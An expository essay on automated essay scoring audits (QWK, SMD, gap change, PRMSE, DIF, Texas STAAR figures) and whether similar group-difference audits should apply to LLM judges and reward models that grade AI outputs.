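# Should AI Graders of Model Outputs Be Audited for Group Differences, as Automated Essay Scoring Is?

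## Machine graders of essays and of model outputs

Automated essay scoring uses software to score essays that people write for tests. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, and large testing programmes now rely on it, often with a human rater scoring the same essay. Companies that develop AI models similarly use other AI systems to grade their models' answers, summaries and computer code, because the models produce more than any staff could read.

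When a machine scores essays, testing programmes routinely compare its scores with human scores of the same essays, separately for groups such as women and men, Black and white test-takers, or native speakers and learners of English. AI developers mostly lack such a routine. Whether it makes sense for them depends a good deal on how machine graders of essays and of model outputs work and what their scores are used for.

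### Engines that score essays

An essay-scoring engine is software that scores essays written by people, and it is usually built to predict the score that trained human raters would give. Ellis Page, the American educational psychologist who built the first one, could not make a computer judge an argument. Instead, he counted features that tend to accompany good writing, such as length and the number of commas, and fitted a formula that predicted the human grade from those counts. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) traces the field back to Page's work and identifies two requirements that later researchers set for any engine. Its scores should be reliable, meaning consistent, and valid, which roughly means that they reflect the skill the test is supposed to measure.

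The best-known modern engine is e-rater, which belongs to ETS, the organisation behind the TOEFL English test and the GRE. It is a feature-based engine. To build one, linguists and programmers decide which features of an essay correspond to the rubric (the written scoring guide), such as errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation or how far the writer develops an idea, and write code to measure or approximate them. They then fit a statistical model, in the simplest case a linear regression, to a sample of essays that human raters have already scored. This gives the feature weights that best reproduce the human scores. To score a new essay, the engine measures each feature, multiplies it by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total to the test's scale. Anyone with access to the weights can see why one essay scored higher than another.

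Later engines are less transparent. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024) order the approaches from most to least transparent. General linguistic features, such as the presence of certain keywords or short runs of words, come after handcrafted ones and are not deliberately tied to the rubric. Embeddings, the long lists of numbers in which a language model encodes a text, come next. In all of these approaches, developers still fit the engine to human ratings.

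The last approach on their list uses a large language model (LLM), a system trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and does not require human scores. A testing programme can give the model the rubric and the essay and instruct it to return a score. The programme can also put a few scored essays in the prompt as examples, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on essays with human scores. If it does neither, Casabianca and colleagues point out, nothing in the system ties its scores to human ratings. The scores may still agree well with human ratings, but the programme has to check. The researchers conclude that a prompted model needs more supporting evidence than a feature-based engine does.

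Human ratings became the standard largely because essays have no answer key and there was nothing else to use. The rubric was written for people to apply, the programmes had been reporting human scores for decades, and a machine's score had to mean the same thing to a university or an employer as a person's. The engine also had to be fitted to some set of scores, and the human scores already existed.

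In the process for producing human scores that Casabianca and colleagues describe, a programme recruits raters with the right skills, trains them on annotated sample essays and tests them before they may score. During scoring, it mixes in essays that experts have already scored to check each rater's accuracy, and it has two raters score a sample of the same essays to see how closely they agree. These steps make human scores more consistent but not necessarily correct, because raters can share a prejudice.

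A human reference score is the human score that a machine score of the same text is compared with. It may come from one rater or several. *iRULER* (2026), a paper on AI feedback for people revising their writing, used an LLM to score essays. To check the LLM's scores, the researchers had two expert English tutors score a random half of the essays with the same rubric, without telling them which kind of feedback each writer had received. The average of the two tutors' scores served as the reference. The researchers call it "ground truth", a common term in machine learning that somewhat overstates the authority of two tutors' scores.

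### Graders of model outputs

A model grader is an AI system that scores or ranks the outputs of AI models. The two main types produce their scores differently.

An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts with instructions or a rubric to score or compare outputs. Suppose a developer is testing how well a chatbot answers medical questions, and one question is what to do about a small child's fever. The developer sends the question and the chatbot's answer to a second language model, with a rubric for scoring whether the advice is accurate, whether it covers when to call a doctor, and whether a worried parent could follow it. The second model returns a score, such as 7 out of 10, and a short explanation. In another common arrangement, the judge receives answers from two chatbots and picks the better one. Both procedures are nearly the same as scoring an essay with a prompted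 language model, and sometimes the underlying model is the same.

Developers train a reward model on human preferences and use its scores to train or rank other models. To build one, they show people pairs of answers to the same request and record which answer each person prefers. They then train the reward model to give any answer a single score, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first. The reward model can then score new answers without human judges. For example, suppose a model being trained is asked for a polite letter to a landlord about fixing the heating. It writes two versions, and the reward model scores them 1.8 and 0.4. The training procedure adjusts the internal settings of the model being trained to make letters like the first more likely, and repeats this over many requests.

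In one respect, reward models are closer to e-rater than LLM judges are, because developers fit them to human judgements from the start. But essay raters apply a published rubric after passing a qualifying test, whereas people comparing two chatbot answers may have detailed guidelines or only the instruction to pick the better one. Developers also publish much less about how they choose and check these people than testing programmes do about their raters.

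The scores have three main uses. Leaderboards, the public tables that rank AI models, often rely on them. A judge compares two models' answers to a fixed set of questions, and models are ranked by their share of wins. Companies also use the scores to decide whether to release a new version of a model. A team can run the old and new versions on the same requests, have a judge score both for accuracy or for compliance with a safety policy, and hold the new version back if it does worse. The third use is training, as with the landlord letter, where LLM judges now often supplement or replace reward models. Unlike a leaderboard score, a training score helps shape the next model, which can pick up the grader's habits.

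Essay scores help decide whether a person graduates or gets a university place. That person has a gender and a first language, and might take legal action over a score. This largely explains why testing programmes began to compare scores across groups.

### When a difference between groups is bias

In a group audit, auditors compare the scores that the machine and human raters gave the same texts, group by group. They check whether the machine adds a difference between the groups that is not in the human scores.

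A group gap is the difference between two groups' mean scores under one scorer. The audit checks whether the engine's gap differs from the human raters' gap. If human raters on an English test score native speakers above learners on average, and an engine reproduces exactly that difference, the engine passes. If the raters on a second test score the two groups alike but the engine scores learners lower, perhaps because it counts every odd preposition as an error while the raters overlook them, the engine fails. An engine that lowered everyone's score by the same amount would pass, whatever else might be wrong with it.

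The testing profession's main reference on bias is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Under the 1999 edition, a test is biased when flaws in it, or in the way people use it, make the same score mean different things for members of different groups. The current edition, from 2014, keeps close to that idea. According to the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, a fair test under this edition measures the same skill in everyone who takes it, and a mathematics test is unfair if it is so wordy that it really measures reading. The 2014 edition also treats fairness as part of validity and as something that needs attention at every stage from design to use, according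 to the Buros summary of its fairness chapter.

According to the *Standards*, group differences in average scores "should trigger heightened scrutiny for possible sources of test bias", but they do not by themselves show that a test is biased or unfair. NCME quoted this passage in *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019), a reply to people who had asked the University of California to stop using admissions tests and had cited score differences between racial and ethnic groups as a sign of bias. NCME argued that schools, teachers and courses are unequal, that an accurate test of learning would reflect this, and that the test should not be blamed for it.

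NCME is the professional body for people who make tests, and its comparison of a test to a thermometer holds only if someone has checked the test. NCME is still right that a gap between groups could come from an accurate test or a biased one, and that further evidence is needed to tell which. The same is true when there is no gap, because two errors could be cancelling each other out.

The group audit supplies one piece of that evidence. It compares machine and human scores on the same essays, which removes unequal schooling from the comparison and leaves only the difference between the two scorers. The audit does not test whether the human raters were fair or whether the essay question was sensible.

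Automated scoring was just becoming common when the 2014 edition of the *Standards* came out, and Casabianca and colleagues count three places where the *Standards* deal with it. In announcing that edition, AERA mentioned a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate systems such as automated essay scoring. ETS has since written its own, much more detailed *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (a constructed response is one that the test-taker writes or speaks instead of picking from a list), partly in the hope of setting norms for AI scoring across the field.

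A revision of the *Standards* is under way, but no new edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2014 position on group differences still stands. The three organisations named the revision committee in June 2024. In a survey by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, NCME members asked for the new text to cover AI and automation and to address fairness throughout. According to NCME's *President's Message* of June 2026, the draft was on track for public comment in early autumn, and the August message still listed the revision as in progress.

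### Why the question comes up now

For most of their history, machine graders of essays and of model outputs had little to do with each other. Essay-scoring engines were specialised products controlled by testing companies, but a general-purpose language model can now do both jobs with little more than a different rubric in the prompt. Research on the two is also starting to overlap. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits LLM essay scores for faults that testing specialists have long looked for in human raters, including severity (scoring everyone too low) and halo (letting one strong quality raise the scores for all the others). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites both essay-grading studies and work on judging chatbots. NCME has set up a task force on responsible AI, and its plans include helping AI and data science professionals understand the principles of measurement.

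The concern about group bias in essay scoring also seems to apply to model graders. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, warn that opaque scoring models can reproduce or amplify biases in their training data and disadvantage some groups of students. A model grader built on the same kind of language model has had much the same training data. Yet published audits of model graders mostly test for other biases, such as a preference for long answers or for the answer that comes first in the prompt.

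There may be a good reason for that. An essay has an author who can report their ethnicity or first language, but a chatbot's answer has no such author, so it is not obvious whose group to record. Or the reason may be only that AI developers came to grading from computer science and never adopted the testing profession's routines. The question is whether they should now audit AI graders of model outputs for group differences, as testing programmes audit essay-scoring engines.

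## How essay-scoring programmes compare groups

A testing programme usually audits its scoring engine before using it on a live test, and many programmes keep checking afterwards. In the audit, the programme gets human scores for a sample of essays, looks up which groups the writers belong to, checks how well the engine agrees with the human raters overall and then for each group, and decides what to do with the engine.

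Statisticians have proposed several ways to compare groups, and the same scoring engine can pass under one and fail under another.

### Human scores and group labels

Raters should score a random sample of essays that the developers did not use to build the engine, because an engine usually performs better on the essays it was trained on than on new ones.

Some essays need scores from two human raters who work independently. The agreement between the raters is a reasonable benchmark for a machine, and the second score also lets a statistician estimate how much of the variation in human scores is noise, meaning variation that depends on which rater scored the essay. Second scores cost money, so programmes often buy few of them. Johnson and McCaffrey (2023), in *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, use a school reading test on which raters scored every response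 once but only about 5% twice.

Group labels generally come from registration data or school records. For example, *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) used the native languages that people reported when taking an English speaking test. These labels were fairly crude, since all varieties of Spanish were treated as one group, as were all varieties of Arabic.

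### Overall agreement

Most programmes start from the criteria in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012), which was written for high-stakes tests that use a scoring engine alongside human raters.

Its main statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures how closely two sets of scores for the same essays agree. A two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The formula is

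QWK = 1 − D / E

where D is the average squared difference between an essay's two scores, and E is what that average would be if someone paired the two sets of scores at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Suppose raters score 100 essays from 1 to 3 and give 30 essays a 1, 40 a 2 and 30 a 3, while an engine gives 25 a 1, 50 a 2 and 25 a 3. The engine matches the raters on 70 essays and differs by one point on the other 30, so D is 0.30. Pairing the same scores at random would give an E of 1.10. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.30/1.10, or about .73.

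That would just pass, because the framework requires a QWK, or an ordinary correlation, of at least .70 between engine and raters. The threshold is .70 because an engine with that correlation accounts for roughly half of the variation in scores (.70 squared is .49), as Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*.

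The framework also limits "degradation", the drop from the agreement between two human raters to the agreement between the engine and a rater. The drop should be less than .10, so if two raters agree at .85, the engine and a rater should agree at more than .75. Sometimes there is no drop. LaFlair reports in *Computational Psychometrics for Digital-First Assessments* that, for the first version of the Duolingo English Test's writing grader, kappa was .82 between the machine and the average human grade and .79 between the human graders. This comparison slightly favours the machine, because an average of several grades contains less noise than a single grade and is easier to predict.

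To catch an engine that is too severe or too generous with everyone, programmes calculate the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (mean machine score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the scores

Its absolute value should be under .15. Williamson and colleagues suggested a standard deviation that pools the human and machine scores. Johnson and McCaffrey think the standard deviation of the human scores may be more suitable when machine scores replace human ones.

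These limits are conventions that vary between programmes. PARCC, a school test shared by several US states, accepted a QWK as low as .40, though it also required a correlation of .70 and exact agreement on at least 65% of responses.

### The gap change

The 2012 framework, as summarised by Johnson and McCaffrey, has four checks for group differences. A programme should calculate the SMD within each group, check whether the engine and raters agree about equally well in every group, estimate the reliability of the test scores for each group, and check whether machine scores predict some outside measure equally well across groups.

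Only the SMD has a numerical threshold. Its absolute value should be under .10 in each group, and Loukina and colleagues give the same figure. This is stricter than the .15 threshold for the whole sample, presumably because an error that affects one group is harder to defend than one that affects everybody. In Johnson and McCaffrey's experience, the SMD is also the most common fairness check. It was the only one required in a recent competition to score answers from NAEP, the US national survey of school achievement.

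A set of group SMDs does not directly show whether the engine has changed the gap between two groups. For that, write M_A and M_B for the mean machine scores of groups A and B, and H_A and H_B for their mean human scores. Then

gap change = (M_A − M_B) − (H_A − H_B) = (M_A − H_A) − (M_B − H_B)

The right-hand side rearranges the terms to show why an engine's general severity doesn't affect the result. If the engine takes half a point off everyone's score, both brackets fall by half a point and their difference stays the same.

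Here is an example in which the human scores have a standard deviation of 1, so that differences in points are also SMDs if the programme divides by the human standard deviation:

| | Human mean | Machine mean | Machine minus human | After removing the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| Group B | 3.5 | 2.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Gap (A minus B) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

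Both groups fail badly, at −0.6 and −0.8, mostly because the machine scores both groups lower than the human raters do. If the groups are the same size, the average shift is −0.7, and the programme can cancel it by adding 0.7 to every score. Group A then comes out 0.1 too high and group B 0.1 too low. The gap between the groups is still 0.7, compared with 0.5 under the human raters, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the gap.

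After the correction, each group is exactly at the .10 limit. With slightly smaller errors, both groups would pass even though the engine had widened the gap between them by almost 0.2. Conversely, two groups with SMDs of −0.12 would both fail, although the gap between them had not changed.

The sizes of the groups matter as well. If group A makes up 90% of the test-takers, the average shift is −0.62, and cancelling it leaves group A at +0.02 and group B at −0.18. The gap change is the same 0.2 as before, but nearly all of the remaining error now falls on the smaller group. So it seems sensible to report the gap change as well as the SMDs. (Subtracting one published SMD from another only approximates it if the programme divided each by that group's own standard deviation.)

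### Comparing people with the same human score

A scoring engine can change the gap between groups' scores without any information about the groups. Loukina and colleagues showed this with simulated engines, which they had designed themselves and so knew the workings of. They used real human scores, from 1 to 4, for the spoken answers of 4,452 people, split equally among native speakers of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish.

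One engine was a regression that predicted the human score of each answer from a copy of that score with random noise added. It did not use native language, and its scores correlated at .83 with the human ones. Even so, its SMD was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers, so it failed the group check for both.

The noise caused this. When a regression has imperfect information, its predictions lie closer to the overall average than the real scores do, so it scores strong candidates too low and weak candidates too high. The German speakers were the stronger group, with a mean human score of 3.35, compared with 2.29 for the Japanese speakers.

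Johnson and McCaffrey work out how large this effect should be. They define an essay's true score as the average it would get from all possible raters. Suppose a linear engine is the best available predictor of true scores and treats people with the same true score alike, whatever their group. Then

group SMD = −(1 − r²) × d

where r is the correlation between machine scores and true scores, and d is how far the group's true mean lies above the overall mean, in standard deviations. With an r² of .80 and a group half a standard deviation above average, the SMD is −0.10, which is already at the limit. A group half a standard deviation below average gets +0.10, and the engine has narrowed the gap between them by 0.2.

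The effect shrinks if the programme rescales the machine scores to have the same spread as the human scores. It disappears if the engine also tracks true scores as closely as a single rater does. ETS often rescaled its scores this way when the 2012 framework came out, which helps explain why the SMD looked like a good test of fairness at the time.

Loukina and colleagues propose three measures to distinguish between the possibilities. All three use the error on each response, which is the machine score minus the human score (S − H).

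- Overall score accuracy: square the errors and fit a regression that predicts them from group membership. The share of variation that the regression explains (its R²) shows whether the engine is less accurate for some groups, in whichever direction.
- Overall score difference: predict the error itself, without squaring, from group membership. A large R² means that the engine scores some groups higher or lower than the raters did, much as the SMD would show.
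- Conditional score difference: predict the error from the human score alone, then add group membership and see how much R² rises. The rise is the part of the error that group membership explains among people with the same human score.

For the blind engine, native language explained 5.8% of the variation in error before the researchers accounted for human scores, and no detectable amount afterwards.

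Another simulated engine shows why the distinction matters. It used only the country a person came from and the country where they took the test, and no information about how they spoke. The overall score difference showed almost no disparity between groups, with native language explaining 0.2% of the variation in error. A regression on country gives each group roughly its correct average, so the engine scored fluent Japanese speakers too low and halting ones too high, and the errors cancelled out. The problem was clear in the conditional score difference, which had an R² of about 21%.

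The SMDs also showed it, at +0.93 for German speakers and −0.70 for Japanese speakers, but only because the researchers standardised the human and machine scores separately before subtracting. This method exaggerates group differences when an engine's scores are bunched together. The formula given earlier, which subtracts first, would have produced small values for the same engine. Anyone reading that an engine passed "the SMD check" therefore needs to know which formula was used.

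A simpler way to hold proficiency constant is to match the groups. Loukina and colleagues drew 450 responses per language so that every language had the same distribution of human scores. The blind engine's SMDs then fell below 0.02, while the SMDs of the engine that used only countries stayed high. Matching is easy to explain to people who don't know regression. But the matched sample included only 2,700 of the 6,768 test responses, and 80% of those had a human score of 3, so it provided little evidence about the strongest and weakest speakers.

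### Allowing for noise in the human scores

The conditional score difference also has a weakness, because one rater's score is a noisy measure of the true score. If a writer from a high-scoring group and a writer from a low-scoring group each get a 3 from a single rater, the first writer's true score is probably a little higher, since a 3 is more likely to be an underestimate for someone from a group that usually scores higher. An engine that tracked true scores perfectly would score the first writer's essay higher, and the regression would show a group difference caused only by rater noise.

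The false difference can be big enough to matter. If the reliability of a single human score within each group is .70, the false difference is about 30% of the gap between the groups' true means, or 0.15 points for the gap of 0.5 in the worked example. The simulations could not have revealed this problem, because Loukina and colleagues built their blind engines from the recorded human scores rather than true scores.

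Johnson and McCaffrey's remedy is errors-in-variables regression. They predict the machine score from the true score and group membership:

machine score = a + b × true score + group effect + error

Nobody can observe the true score, so they use the first human score in its place and estimate its noise from the double-scored responses. They subtract that noise from the calculation, and the remaining group effects estimate what the engine adds for people with equal true scores. They also offer a structural equation model, which estimates the same relationships at once but relies on stronger assumptions about how scores are distributed. On one of three reading questions, the structural model found a statistically significant group difference and the regression did not. An earlier paper, Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in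 Automated Scoring*, instead combines human and machine scores into one stand-in for the true score.

Noise also distorts the measures of overall agreement. A mediocre QWK may mean that the engine is poor, or that the raters were inconsistent and no engine could have matched them. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) separates the two:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine score and true score) / (variance of true scores)

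The numerator is the average squared difference between machine and human scores, minus the noise variance of the human scores. Suppose human scores have a variance of 1 and two raters correlate at .80. Then 0.80 of the variance is true-score variance and 0.20 is noise. If the average squared difference between machine and human scores is 0.36, subtracting the noise leaves 0.16, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.16/0.80, or .80. Without the correction, the same engine would seem to explain only 64% of the variance.

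The correction does not always make the engine look better. Casabianca and colleagues found a test question with an excellent QWK (.86) and SMD (.01) but a PRMSE of only .25.

PRMSE measures accuracy, and it can compare groups only if a programme has enough double-scored essays to calculate it for each one. Scoring every group too harshly by the same amount lowers PRMSE without affecting the gap change. PRMSE still matters to a group audit because, if an engine tracks true scores badly, something other than the quality of the writing is affecting its scores. Casabianca and colleagues warn that this could be related to group membership.

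### Using the rest of the test

So far, the reference has always been a human score of the same essay. Test developers have long looked for unfair questions using differential item functioning (DIF), which takes the rest of the test as its reference. A question shows DIF if equally proficient people from different groups tend to get different scores on it.

In the common Mantel-Haenszel procedure, the analyst sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women with a total of 20 points get a question right. The men's odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the women's are 50 to 50, or 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. The procedure tests whether the ratio is 1 across all the bands. For essays, which have more than two possible scores, analysts use versions of the method that compare average scores within each band.

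LaFlair considers DIF analysis essential for automatically scored tasks, and gives speech recognition as an example. Developers train most recognisers without recordings of language learners. A learner with an intelligible accent may therefore lose points on a speaking task because the software transcribed their speech incorrectly. If such learners do well elsewhere on the test, the speaking task will show DIF.

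DIF analysis also works on human scores, so it can help check whether the raters are fair. Johnson and McCaffrey insist on checking this first, because their methods assume it. But DIF analysis needs a test with enough other questions that are fair and measure much the same skill. If a group writes better than it reads, an essay on a test made up mostly of reading questions will show DIF even if nothing is wrong with the scoring.

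Some researchers apply the same idea to the features inside a scoring engine. For example, they might check whether, among people with the same essay score, one group uses longer words than another. Johnson and McCaffrey find this helpful for tracing a problem that another method has detected, but unreliable for detecting one. If every feature favours a group by the same amount, that group's machine scores rise too, so comparing people with equal machine scores hides the bias.

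### The decision

ETS's best practices, as Johnson and McCaffrey describe them, leave the threshold for acting on these results to the judgement of the programme, which should consider whether a human also scores the essay, what is at stake for the test-taker and how much the essay counts towards the total score.

If an engine fails, the programme can drop the question, return it to human raters, or remove the features that cause the difference. It can also refit the engine with a penalty on group differences, which gives up some accuracy to make the groups more equal. Johnson and McCaffrey tried this and are cautious about it. Removing differences between language groups may create differences between men and women, and bringing one group's machine scores closer to its human scores can push another group's further away. They concluded that it might be best not to use automated scoring at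 all for the question they tried to repair.

### What Texas reports by group

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers one of the larger programmes in operation. STAAR is the state's school test, and its reading and language arts papers include short answers and essays. In spring 2024, an engine from the company Cambium Assessment scored about 9.7 million responses, and its score was final for about 72% of them. A random sample of roughly 10% of responses went to human raters, and the group comparison uses this sample. Other responses went to raters because the engine had low confidence in its score or the response looked unusual. Two raters scored each essay in the random sample, and a second rater scored a quarter of the short answers.

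For short answers, the agency requires the engine's exact agreement with the human score to be at most 5.25 percentage points below the agreement between two raters, its QWK to be at most .10 below theirs, and its SMD to be at most .15 in either direction. For essays, it requires a QWK of at least .70 and applies the same SMD limit.

The agency reports all three statistics separately for girls, boys, Black, Latino and white students, economically disadvantaged students, and emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. It does not report gap changes, conditional score differences or PRMSE. The framework limits the SMD to .15 for the whole sample and .10 for each group, but the agency allows .15 for each group.

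One reading question for eight- and nine-year-olds shows how much these choices matter. The engine scored all seven groups higher than the human raters did, with SMDs from 0.11 for boys and Black students to 0.15 for white students. (The agency's own figures have the opposite sign because it subtracts the machine score from the human score.) Every group passes with a limit of 0.15 but would fail with a limit of 0.10, although machine scoring changed the gap between white and Black students by only about 0.04. On the grade 9 essay's score for spelling and grammar, the overall SMD was smaller, at −0.08, but machine scoring narrowed the gap between white students (−0.13) and emergent bilingual students (−0.04) by about 0.09, more than twice the change on the reading question.

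The breakdown by group showed a problem that the overall figures did not. On one grade 10 question, the engine's exact agreement was an acceptable 4.6 points below the raters' for all students, but the gap was unacceptably large for boys (5.5 points) and emergent bilingual students (5.8 points). The agency does not list this among its next steps.

There are two reasons to treat the group figures with some caution. Cambium had also used part of the random sample to train the final version of the engine, which probably makes its agreement with the raters look slightly better than it would on new responses. The more serious problem seems to be that the agency's comparison leaves out essays the engine automatically scores as zero, which make up about a tenth of all essays. These are essays of eight words or fewer, essays that mostly copy the reading passage, and essays written mainly in Spanish.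 The agency publishes the share of automatic zeros for each question but not for each group, so an outsider cannot tell whether emergent bilingual students get more of them, or whether a human rater would have given those essays zero too.

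## The main positions on extending the audit

Texas can report scoring errors by group because schools keep records of their pupils, but a company whose model grader has scored 10,000 chatbot answers has no such records. This lack of records could be a problem to fix, or it could be a sign that the essay-scoring audit does not belong in model evaluation.

People who work on model graders have rarely argued in print about whether to extend the audit. Most publish the audit they prefer without discussing the alternatives, so the strongest case for each position is partly reconstructed from their work. The four positions overlap, and someone could reasonably hold two at once.

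### Require the same audit

An LLM scores a chatbot's answer in nearly the same way as an essay, and people act on both scores. A wrong essay score harms one test-taker, but a wrong reward score, repeated over many thousands of requests, can train a model to write in a way that suits some users better than others. If testing programmes check their scoring engines for group differences before using them, AI developers arguably should do the same with their graders.

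Good overall figures can also hide an error that affects one group. Suppose a grader's scores correlate at .85 with human scores, and the grader then starts taking half a standard deviation off the score of every text linked to one group. If that group makes up 5% of the texts and is otherwise typical, the correlation falls only to about .845. The overall SMD moves by 0.025, far below the .15 limit, while the SMD within the group moves by 0.5, five times the limit of .10.

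*LLM Judges as Raters* contains a real case of an error that overall figures missed, although the error was in severity, not a difference between groups. Twelve LLMs scored 977 Brazilian practice essays, and their correlations with the human scores were similar (.47 to .56). Yet the average scores of the most lenient and the most severe LLM were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Correlation cannot detect this because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

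Nobody appears to have argued in print for applying the whole essay-scoring audit to model outputs. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, come closest. They borrowed differential rater functioning, a method that testing specialists use to check whether an examiner is harsher on some groups of examinees, and applied it to nine LLMs. The LLMs rated up to 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, and people had already rated the same comments. The statistical model was

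log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = H − D − S − T − G

where p_k is the probability that the LLM picks a given answer category and p_(k−1) the probability that it picks the next milder one. H is how hateful the comment is, D is how hateful a comment must be before raters say yes to the question, S is the LLM's severity (here, its reluctance to give a hateful rating), and T is the threshold for the category. G is the extra severity that the LLM applies to comments about a particular group. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed H and D at values estimated from the human ratings. G therefore shows whether an LLM treats comments about Muslims, for example, differently from other comments that people found equally hateful. This is close in purpose to the conditional score difference.

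Of the 126 values of G, one for each pairing of nine LLMs and 14 groups, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine LLMs were more likely to call a comment hateful when it targeted Muslims than the human ratings would predict, and most were less likely to do so when it targeted gay people. With thousands of comments, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the count of 82 shows that such differences are common but not how large they are. The study also grouped comments by the people they targeted, whereas an essay audit groups texts by author. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend the same methods for LLM judges of model outputs, because only the thing being scored changes, but they did not test the methods on such judges.

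In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) audited eight reward models, which grade model outputs. They took 2,000 research papers from each of eight academic fields. The reward models scored each paper's published abstract as the answer to a request to write an abstract for that paper's title. The researchers treated each field as a social group and assumed that published abstracts are equally good in every field. Every reward model gave some fields higher average scores than others, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed significantly.

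This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Song and colleagues had no human scores, so they could measure the gaps between groups but not whether those gaps differed from the ones human graders would produce. Economists may write better abstracts than physicists. A constant difference between fields may also do no harm in training. If a reward model added five points to every answer to a physics request, it would still rank those answers in the same order, and training on its scores would have the same effect. The extra points would matter only if someone compared scores across requests, for instance by accepting every answer above a fixed score.

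An easier approach, which needs no records of real people, is to add a group label to the prompt. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached invented labels, including age, gender and ethnicity, to the texts that six LLM judges were comparing, and counted how often the verdict changed. But chatbot answers seldom come with an ethnicity label, and a judge that ignores an explicit label might still react to a dialect.

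The full audit would take much more work. Casabianca and colleagues suggest running DIF analyses on the human scores and then on the machine scores, in addition to comparing means and agreement by group. They also note that some groups are too small to assess, even in testing programmes that record every test-taker's group.

### The July 2026 disclosure

Assuncao (2026), in *Subgroup-Blind DIF Harness for LLM Judges*, proposes a system that uses DIF to check LLMs that score learners' work, such as a written argument or an explanation of a sum, when the scores help decide whether a learner moves up. The worry is that an LLM might underrate a correct answer because the learner wrote it in African American Vernacular English or in a second language, or reasoned in an unusual but valid way.

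The document is a defensive publication, meant to stop others from patenting the idea later. It appeared on Technical Disclosure Commons, a free website that bepress runs at Google's request. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, authors create an account and upload their document, and the site dates it automatically. The abstract describes a design and reports no results, so it is not evidence that LLM judges have this bias or that the system would detect it.

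The design has five steps:

1. The LLM scores every response exactly as it would in live use, with no access to group labels.
2. The auditor then matches the scores to a separate table of labels.
3. The auditor compares learners whom human raters judged equally competent and puts the group difference into one of three classes, A, B or C. Only differences that harm the group of concern count.
4. The LLM also scores matched pairs that show the same competence in different styles of writing, and the auditor checks that it doesn't mark one style down by more than a set tolerance.
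5. Nobody can sign off the LLM as fair unless people supplied the labels, the matched pairs are real and not synthetic, and the LLM has passed both checks.

The last step is a sensible safeguard, since someone could easily generate artificial pairs until the LLM passed. The third differs from ordinary DIF analysis because it matches learners on human labels instead of the rest of the test, so noise in those labels could create a false group difference. Assuncao also presents the use of DIF on a grader as new, although testing specialists have long used differential rater functioning for much the same purpose.

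The proposal does not cover graders of model outputs. A developer who tried to use it on chatbot answers could not complete the second step, because they would have no table of labels.

### Audit the properties that evaluations record

A developer may know nothing about the people behind a chatbot's answer but does know the answer's length, language and task, which model wrote it, and whether it was presented to the judge first or second. Testing whether these properties affect the judge's decisions takes no guesswork and sometimes no human scores. For example, a developer can test for a preference for the first answer by swapping the two answers and running the judge again.

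These properties also matter directly for comparing models, which is the usual purpose of the scores. If a judge favors answers from its own model family, that family rises on the leaderboard. Model families are arguably the groups that a grader of model outputs should treat equally. Researchers who audit these properties have not argued that group audits are unnecessary; that claim is inferred from what they choose to test.

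The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has the most general version. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a regression that assesses the grader and the evaluated models at the same time. In simplified form, it is

score = b0 + b1 × grader + b2 × model + b3 × (grader and model combined)

Here b1 shows whether the machine grades more severely than a human, b2 shows which model gives better answers, and b3 shows whether a given grader favours a given model. (The full version first predicts a position on a continuous scale and then converts it to a score from 1 to 10.) Suppose a human expert gives model A an average of 7 and model B an average of 6, while an LLM judge from A's family gives them 7 and 5. The judge has widened the gap from one point to two, and b3 measures that change. This is the same gap change measured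 in essay scoring, but between two models instead of two groups of people.

Dubois and colleagues show how to extend the regression to compare the severity of individual graders, find questions on which graders disagree, and test for a preference for long answers. They also cover circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Their list of questions includes nothing about groups of people, but an analyst who knew the dialect of each text could add it as another variable. They mention a convention of ignoring standardised differences between −0.1 and 0.1, the same size as the .10 limit for group SMDs. All their examples use simulated data, so they show how to find a bias but not how common it is.

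Other researchers concentrate on a single problem. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, study judges that systematically favour or disfavour their own outputs. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes software that tests whether an answer's score stays the same after edits that preserve its meaning and changes after edits that alter it. Rewriting an answer in another dialect seems to preserve its meaning, so a tool like this could probably run a simple test for group differences too.

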